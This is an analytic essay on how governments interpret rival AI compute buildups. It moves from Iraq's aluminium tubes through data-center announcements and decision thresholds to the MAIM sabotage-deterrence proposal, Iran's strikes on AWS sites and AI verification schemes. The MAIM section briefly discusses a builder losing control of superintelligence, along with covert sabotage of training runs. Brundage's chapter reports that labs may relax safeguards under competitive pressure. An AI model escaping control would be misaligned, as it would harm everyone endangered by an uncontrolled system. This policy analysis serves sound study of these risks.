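CIA analysts mistook ordinary Iraqi military equipment for part of a nuclear program. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and officials seized a shipment in Jordan. The analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They pointed to the strong alloy, the tight manufacturing tolerances, the high price and the secrecy of the purchase.

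Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed because the tubes' walls were about three times too thick for an efficient rotor, and the tubes matched the casing of an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq already made. In the national intelligence estimate of October 2002, most agencies still judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and treated the tubes as strong evidence. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program but did not accept the tubes as evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both judgements.

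After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Engineers seem to have set the tight tolerances to make an inaccurate rocket fly straighter.

The secrecy was especially poor evidence because United Nations sanctions banned Iraq from importing tubes of this kind for any purpose, so it would have had to hide the purchase either way. Export controls have the same effect on purchases of AI chips. The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A Chinese start-up that wants to serve a chatbot and a military laboratory that wants to design weapons would both have to buy such chips through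 intermediaries, so secrecy is weak evidence of which one is buying.

Saddam Hussein made the problem worse. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to suspect that he still had chemical or other unconventional weapons, even as he tried to persuade the United Nations to lift its sanctions. In June 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. In the game above, he resembles the innocent builder with a secret, which in his case was that he did not have the weapons.

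Historians dispute how deliberate this was. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used captured Iraqi records to argue that the regime tried to show it had disarmed. It struggled because admitting old lies would make it look guilty of new ones, and because leaders could not fully control what their subordinates hid or destroyed. Saddam gave his own explanation as a prisoner, when he might have preferred to look cunning rather than incompetent. He could also have wanted to worry Iran at some times and satisfy inspectors at others.

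Both accounts explain why opening up late did not prevent the invasion. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, but American officials treated the gaps in it as further proof of guilt. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The game assumes that observers will believe a builder who opens up, but by then the American government was largely disregarding evidence in Iraq's favor.

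### Announced and built capacity

Compute announcements since 2025 resemble Khrushchev's boast in that a company or government can name a large figure long before it has paid for much of it. The table compares four announcements with capacity that was running or had a firmer basis at the time shown. The percentages are calculated by simple division.

| Announcement | Headline | Firmer figure | Share |
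|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States, January 2025 | 10 gigawatts | About 0.3 gigawatts running at Abilene, autumn 2025 | 3% |
| Chinese AI data centers, 2023–2024 | More than 500 projects | At least 150 running by the end of 2024 | Up to 30% |
| Abu Dhabi AI campus, May 2025 | 5 gigawatts | 0.2 gigawatts scheduled for 2026 | 4% |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | Export approval for up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.07 gigawatts | 4% |

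The Abilene figure assumes two working buildings at Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts each, and the Humain figure assumes about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The rows measure different things, so they do not show which country exaggerates most. A large data center takes years to build, so a low share soon after an announcement is normal, and having 3 percent of its capacity running within a year does not make Stargate a bluff. Checking whether each stage arrives on the date its builder gave is a better test, and it is how observers caught the early claims about Ajman.

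Observers can also track how much money the builder has committed. At the invented site from earlier sections, a builder who had finished the halls but ordered no chips would have spent only about a third of the total cost and could still sell the halls. A chip order that the buyer cannot cancel would be much stronger evidence that the capacity will exist.

Developers in Ohio requested much less power once they had to pay for most of what they reserved. They had asked the utility AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts of new connections. In July 2025 the state's regulator required new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. The utility later reported that requests had fallen to about 13 gigawatts. In Fearon's terms, the rule tied the developers' hands, because it penalized them only if they failed to use what they had requested.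 Some of the 17 gigawatts dropped may have been real projects that could not afford the terms. The rule also separated serious builders from speculative ones, but it did not show whether a project was commercial or military.

Computing capacity can sit unused for mundane reasons. MIT Technology Review, which reported China's 500 projects in March 2025, also cited local reports that up to 80 percent of the new capacity stood idle. The magazine attributed this to local officials and inexperienced investors rushing to build before they had customers, often in places or with equipment that suited nobody.

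### Investors, rivals and other audiences

Before discounting a claim, an observer needs to know whom the speaker wanted to influence, because the same company may have reason to exaggerate to one audience and understate to another.

Publicly traded American companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so their filings are often more careful than their announcements. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In its November quarterly filing, Nvidia warned that there was no assurance of a final agreement. Both statements were accurate, but someone who read only the announcement would have been far too confident that the 10 gigawatts would be deployed. Reported spending is better evidence than either kind of statement, because auditors check it.

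Forecasts for investors also change with the investors' mood. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second is not simply a cut. But the larger figure suited an audience of suppliers and competitors, while the smaller one suited people worried about how OpenAI would pay.

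A rival may respond publicly to a claim, and observers have to discount that response too. When OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate at the White House as a $500 billion project, Elon Musk wrote that they did not have the money. OpenAI's Sam Altman denied it. Musk's comment was poor evidence about Stargate's finances because he was building Colossus and had a strong incentive to make a competitor look weak.

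Companies that depend on restricted chips often have reason to understate what they own. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of export controls. Both figures can be true, because DeepSeek was describing one training run and not its whole stock. Wang gave no proof, and his company sold services to DeepSeek's American competitors.

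In September 2025, after years of saying little about its AI chips, Huawei published a three-year plan for them. It did so the day before a telephone call between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips. The plan may have been a message to Washington that export controls were failing. It also gave Chinese customers information they needed before they gave up Nvidia. Either reading fits Green and Long's two conditions, because publishing the plan gave American officials no easy way to stop the chips, and Huawei could revise the plan later.

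In the Gulf, the most important audience was the American government, which controls exports of the best chips. The United Arab Emirates presented its 5-gigawatt campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025, with American companies to operate much of it. It also promised to invest in American data centers at least as large. Letting American companies run the site is close to opening it in the game above. A host would give up little by doing so if it wanted cloud revenue, but a great deal if it planned to pass the compute to China. The arrangement would be less informative about work the American companies were willing to do themselves, including military work for either government.

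Foreign governments also hear messages meant for shareholders. Lonergan points out that private companies lead AI development and may have different interests from their governments. A chief executive who promises the world's largest training cluster may only want to recruit engineers and raise money. Officials in Beijing could reasonably take the promise as a statement of American national policy, particularly if the executive makes it beside the president at the White House.

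## Acting when the purpose stays uncertain

Governments usually have to act before a rival's purpose is clear, and their actions change the behaviour they are trying to interpret. For example, if officials in Beijing took a chief executive's promise as American policy, they might well respond by building more compute.

### How precautions provoke each other

Compute buildups can create the security dilemma that Jervis described. For example, country A buys 100,000 chips because it fears an export ban. Country B cannot tell this hedge from preparation for military use, so it builds a large site of its own as a precaution. A then sees B's site and concludes that it was right to worry, although neither country meant to threaten the other.

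A's mistake is to treat B's site as independent evidence. Suppose A starts with a 10 percent probability that B is hostile and thinks a hostile B would build the site with a probability of 0.9. If A forgets that B is reacting to A's own purchase, it might think a peaceful B would build with a probability of only 0.3. The site's diagnostic value is then 3, and the probability that B is hostile rises to 25 percent. If A makes the same mistake in a second round, the probability rises to 50 percent. If A accounted for the effect of its own purchase, it might expect even a peaceful B to build with a probability of 0.8. The diagnostic value would then be only 1.125, and the probability of hostility would rise to 11 percent.

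This is another reason to date construction carefully. If B began clearing land well before A ordered its chips, B's site is probably not a response to the order, so A can treat the site as separate evidence.

### The probability at which to act

An observer can make two kinds of mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting against a buildup that turns out to be harmless, and let M be the cost of a miss, which means doing nothing about a buildup that serves the feared use. If p is the probability of the feared use, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. The observer does better to act when

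p > F / (F + M).

With F = 20 and M = 80, the threshold is 20 / 100, or 0.2. The observer should act on a probability just above 20 percent, even though nearly four out of five such alarms will be false.

In the earlier example with the military contract, the probability of military use was between 10 and 22 percent, depending on how many commercial sites have military customers. If an observer's threshold for acting is 20 percent, counting those sites could decide whether the observer acts. An observer with a threshold of 50 percent would wait whatever the count showed, and so has much less reason to do it.

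Two governments can therefore agree on the evidence and still act differently. A country within reach of the builder's armed forces might set F at 20 and M at 80, which gives a threshold of 20 percent. A distant country that buys cloud services from the builder might set F at 60 and M at 40, which gives a threshold of 60 percent. If both accept the figure of 22 percent, the first country acts and the second waits. Allies who argue about whether the intelligence is good enough may in fact be disagreeing about the values of F and M.

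The basic rule assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If a response prevents only a share s of it, the threshold becomes F / (F + s × M). The table applies this formula to four possible responses, with invented values and M fixed at 80.

| Response | F | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private inquiry and more satellite images | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3% |
| A three-month hold on chip deliveries | 5 | 0.5 | 11% |
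| A permanent ban on deliveries | 20 | 0.8 | 24% |
| A physical attack on the site | 400 | 0.5 | 91% |

Reversible responses have lower thresholds because the observer can undo most of the damage if the alarm proves false. At 22 percent, the inquiry and the hold are both better than doing nothing, and the hold is the best of the four options. But a hold is only partly reversible. The buyer may find another supplier, and its government may expect a permanent ban and start stockpiling. The estimate of F has to include these reactions.

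An attack could also provoke retaliation that harms the attacker. With the values in the table, an attack prevents harm worth 40. If retaliation would do more harm than that, attacking is a mistake even if the attacker is certain that its fears are correct.

Conversion time determines how long an observer can gather evidence before acting. If the feared use requires the 145-day training run at the hypothetical site and the response takes 30 days to arrange, the observer can gather evidence for almost four months after the run begins. If the owner only needs to fine-tune an existing model, which takes a day and a half, the observer has to prepare the response in advance.

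### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

An observer can also threaten an attack in advance to deter the builder from starting the feared work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals have reason to fear such a project because the builder could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This reverses the deterrent reading of a buildup, in which the builder deters the observer.

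The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. The next step is physical attacks on the same targets, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and the last is wider hostilities. The paper also argues that builders could not easily protect themselves. Putting a giant data center underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

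For the threat to work, an observer has to be able to tell a project aimed at superintelligence from an attempt to build a better commercial product. It also has to know which sites matter and judge how close the project is to success, because an early attack would look unprovoked and a late one would be useless. The builder has to believe that the observer will notice forbidden work and will leave the site alone if there is none. Volpe found the same combination of threat and promise in nuclear bargaining, where the promise was often harder to believe.

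Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research without human help, and such a project may be especially hard to recognize. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model working around the clock. Running those copies is inference, so much of the work could look like serving customers. The copies would also run experiments, but these might be too small or too varied to produce the steady pattern of one large training run.

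The paper has two answers to this problem. The first is that espionage is easy, since a single undisclosed flaw in employees' phones or messaging software would expose the projects at most companies. The second is that a state able to threaten sabotage would use the threat to demand inspections, so that it can avoid sabotaging ordinary consumer services. In time, AI inspectors might examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules. The first answer is plausible for a commercial developer but less so for a secret government project on isolated networks. The second depends on cooperation, which a rival might refuse.

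Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training runs often go wrong without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the attacker. But a builder who blames a software fault does not learn that anyone objects to the project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side declare beforehand that it is ready to sabotage and what steps it would take. This might make the general threat clear even if individual attacks stayed secret, but it would also encourage builders to conceal their projects.

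Critics doubt that a government would attack the data centers of a nuclear power. The paper's case depends on M being enormous, because a state that lets its rival win might not survive. James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If leaders shared Fearon's view, M would be smaller and the threat of sabotage less credible. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on their beliefs, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead to an attack.

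Even a successful attack might only delay the project. In one quantitative model of attacks on compute, no strategy delayed superintelligence by more than three years if the attack came in the last year of development. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. The government under attack could then give most of its surviving chips to its leading developer, which might cancel much of the delay. These results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and automated research. In response to the general point that attacks may only cause delay, Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not want the standoff to last for decades. They want states to spend the time on inspections and other verification. The delay would then be valuable only if the two sides could still negotiate after one had sabotaged the other.

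### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked commercial data centers in 2026, probably without knowing what the centers were running. Before sunrise on 1 March, its drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon confirmed both hits and said a drone strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

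The attacks came after the United States and Israel had begun their military campaign against Iran. The Revolutionary Guards told Iranian state media that they wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. They gave a different reason in April, when they claimed to have hit Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* quotes them describing those attacks as a response to the killing of Iranians. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that they claimed another attack in Bahrain in July, which CNBC could not verify.

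| Attack | Iran's claim | Independent or company evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 1 March | Attacks on centers that might support enemy forces | Amazon confirmed direct hits on two sites |
| Bahrain, 1 March | A deliberate attack on Amazon's site | Amazon confirmed damage from a strike nearby |
| Bahrain, April | Amazon's site "destroyed" | Amazon confirmed that a second group of data centers failed that month, which took the whole region offline |
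| Dubai, April | A strike on an Oracle data center | No confirmation at the time |
| Bahrain, July | Amazon's central site destroyed by cruise missiles | No confirmation; Amazon's September account describes disruption in March and April only |

The evidence for military use is much weaker than the evidence for the March attacks. Amazon does work for the American military. RUSI notes that it hosts the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, and shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. But cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and the work can move between sites. No public evidence shows that the damaged data centers were doing military work in March. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way. Iran's own statement also suggests that it didn't know, since it mentioned finding out what the sites did.

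Iran may not have needed to know whether a site was military. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt American companies, damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and disrupt daily life. Hitting a purely commercial site would have served all of these aims. A false alarm therefore did Iran very little harm and may even have benefited it, so under the decision rule its threshold for striking was close to zero. A rival in peacetime would have more to lose from hitting the wrong site. Still, inspections that separate commercial from military data centers protect the commercial ones only if the attacker wants to spare them.

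Destroying a site also does not necessarily stop a particular use. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. If a military customer had been among them, it could have continued its work on other chips.

The attacks have changed what some indicators mean. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story, reports that the UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project. Before the war, such features could have been fairly strong evidence of a military use or a deterrent. In the Gulf, they now have an obvious commercial explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, because fortification could look like preparation for a bid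 for dominance, but a host country worried about drones would have good reason to refuse.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

A standoff based on sabotage would prolong the period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to a decisive advance. Sarah Kreps considers this period, before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the main danger. She defines AGI as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Before it arrives, states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them, so they may assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

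Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer if governments and leading companies could follow one another's progress through published tests and compute figures. AGI, once built, might also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a move. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so the uncertain period could be long.

Her argument depends on how much racing raises the annual risk of war, as some invented numbers show. If each year of uncertainty carries a 2 percent chance that a false alarm leads to war, the chance over 20 years is about 33 percent. Shortening the period to 5 years would reduce it to about 10 percent. But if racing raised the annual chance to 8 percent, the chance over 5 years would be about 34 percent, so racing would not have reduced the overall risk.

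Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, believes that racing does raise the risk. He reports that developers now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage acknowledges that better methods may explain some of the shorter testing, but he does not think they explain all of it. The collection's editors add, against Kreps, that competition may make companies and governments less willing to be open. She partly recognizes this, acknowledging that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that does not.

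Her nuclear example also supports her argument less well than it appears to. By the end of 1961, American satellites had removed most of the uncertainty about Soviet missile numbers, yet the Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Khrushchev may have sent missiles to Cuba partly because his weakness had been exposed. Better knowledge of what a rival has does not necessarily calm a crisis, and it leaves the rival's purpose uncertain.

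### What builders can show voluntarily

Builders can reduce the uncertainty more directly by letting others check what they have. The simplest step is to declare each site's chips, owner and use. This gives observers specific claims to test, though the claims are unverified at first, and undeclared chips found later would be much more suspicious than they are today. Observers could check the declared number of chips against records that follow each chip from the factory to its owner. At the hypothetical site, these records could replace the earlier satellite-based range of 43,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents with an actual count.

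Power meters could then help show whether the chips were training a model, and on-site inspectors could check the building's network connections, secure rooms and contracts for signs of its purpose.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programs that protect whistleblowers. A state that defeats one check still faces the others. If three independent checks each caught a violation 60 percent of the time, at least one would catch it about 94 percent of the time. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

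*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines special verification hardware with a data center that both sides have checked and can use for computations on private information. According to the report, the prospects are much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. This limitation matters more for restricting what armies do with the resulting models than for working out what a data center is for.

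An imperfect inspection can still change a decision. Suppose the probability of military use is 22 percent, and an inspection would find military preparations 70 percent of the time if they existed but would mistake other work for them 5 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to 8 percent, below the table's threshold for holding up chip deliveries. If they find something, it rises to about 80 percent, which would justify a permanent ban but not an attack.

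### When access exposes secrets

The access that makes these checks informative can also harm the builder. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough transparency to be confident that its rival is complying, but the same transparency can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war against that rival. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting side without exposing too much about the inspected side. The inspected side's fear of exposure can be reasonable. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

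In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the problem to compute, using the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check a run, monitors might ask about the site's chips, the links between them, its network traffic and the work itself. They could also learn which sites support national security, how quickly the country could mobilize its compute, and how a leading developer organizes its research.

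Daley argues that better technology can hinder monitoring, even if it lets monitors learn more from less access, because AI that is good at finding violations in the data is also good at finding secrets. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The builder also has to consider what a future system could extract from the records monitors keep.

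For example, suppose that inspectors need 40 power readings a day to be confident, and the owner is willing to share up to 60. They can agree on any number from 40 to 60. Better software then cuts the inspectors' requirement to 20 readings, but each reading now reveals so much that the owner will share only 10. Although the monitoring has improved, there is no longer a number that both sides would accept.

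Political opponents of an agreement can make the problem worse. When a builder restricts access, they can cite the remaining doubt about compliance to demand stricter checks. Those checks revive the fear of spying, so the builder restricts access again. Daley cites as a precedent the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

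Daley argues for how the parts could interact but doesn't measure how strongly they do. In the invented example, the result would reverse if the owner's limit fell only to 30 readings. Daley recommends designing each check to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and letting the owner see exactly what the monitors collect and keep. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Joint tests could help settle the disagreement by measuring how much a given check leaks, but time is a difficulty. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for a later nuclear test ban.

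An agreement may also become harder to maintain as it ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. The later the follower secretly resumes its research, the less time it therefore needs to catch up with the frozen frontier. In the paper's main example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years.

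A shorter catch-up time leaves the leader less time to respond, so both sides need more monitoring to discourage cheating. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the workable period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they rest on assumed national interests and growth rates. The model includes only the resources spent on monitoring. It omits the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which could shorten the workable period further.

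### The American–Chinese dialogue

By early October 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

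An incident channel is far more limited than an inspection system, but it could make the least demanding response in the table easier to use. For instance, if American analysts saw a Chinese site suddenly stop serving customers, officials could ask about it privately before anyone held up chip deliveries. The answer might be false, but it would still be a specific claim that the analysts could compare with later evidence.

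Some doubt that the talks can lead to limits. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues that China is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. If that is right, Beijing might welcome talks but resist checks on its own sites. NIPP (2026) also questions counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons.

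Daley thinks an agreement to warn each other about large training runs could be easier to reach than a cap, because both countries could keep developing AI. But the agreement would appeal to them only while neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would gain more from secrecy than from its rival's warnings.
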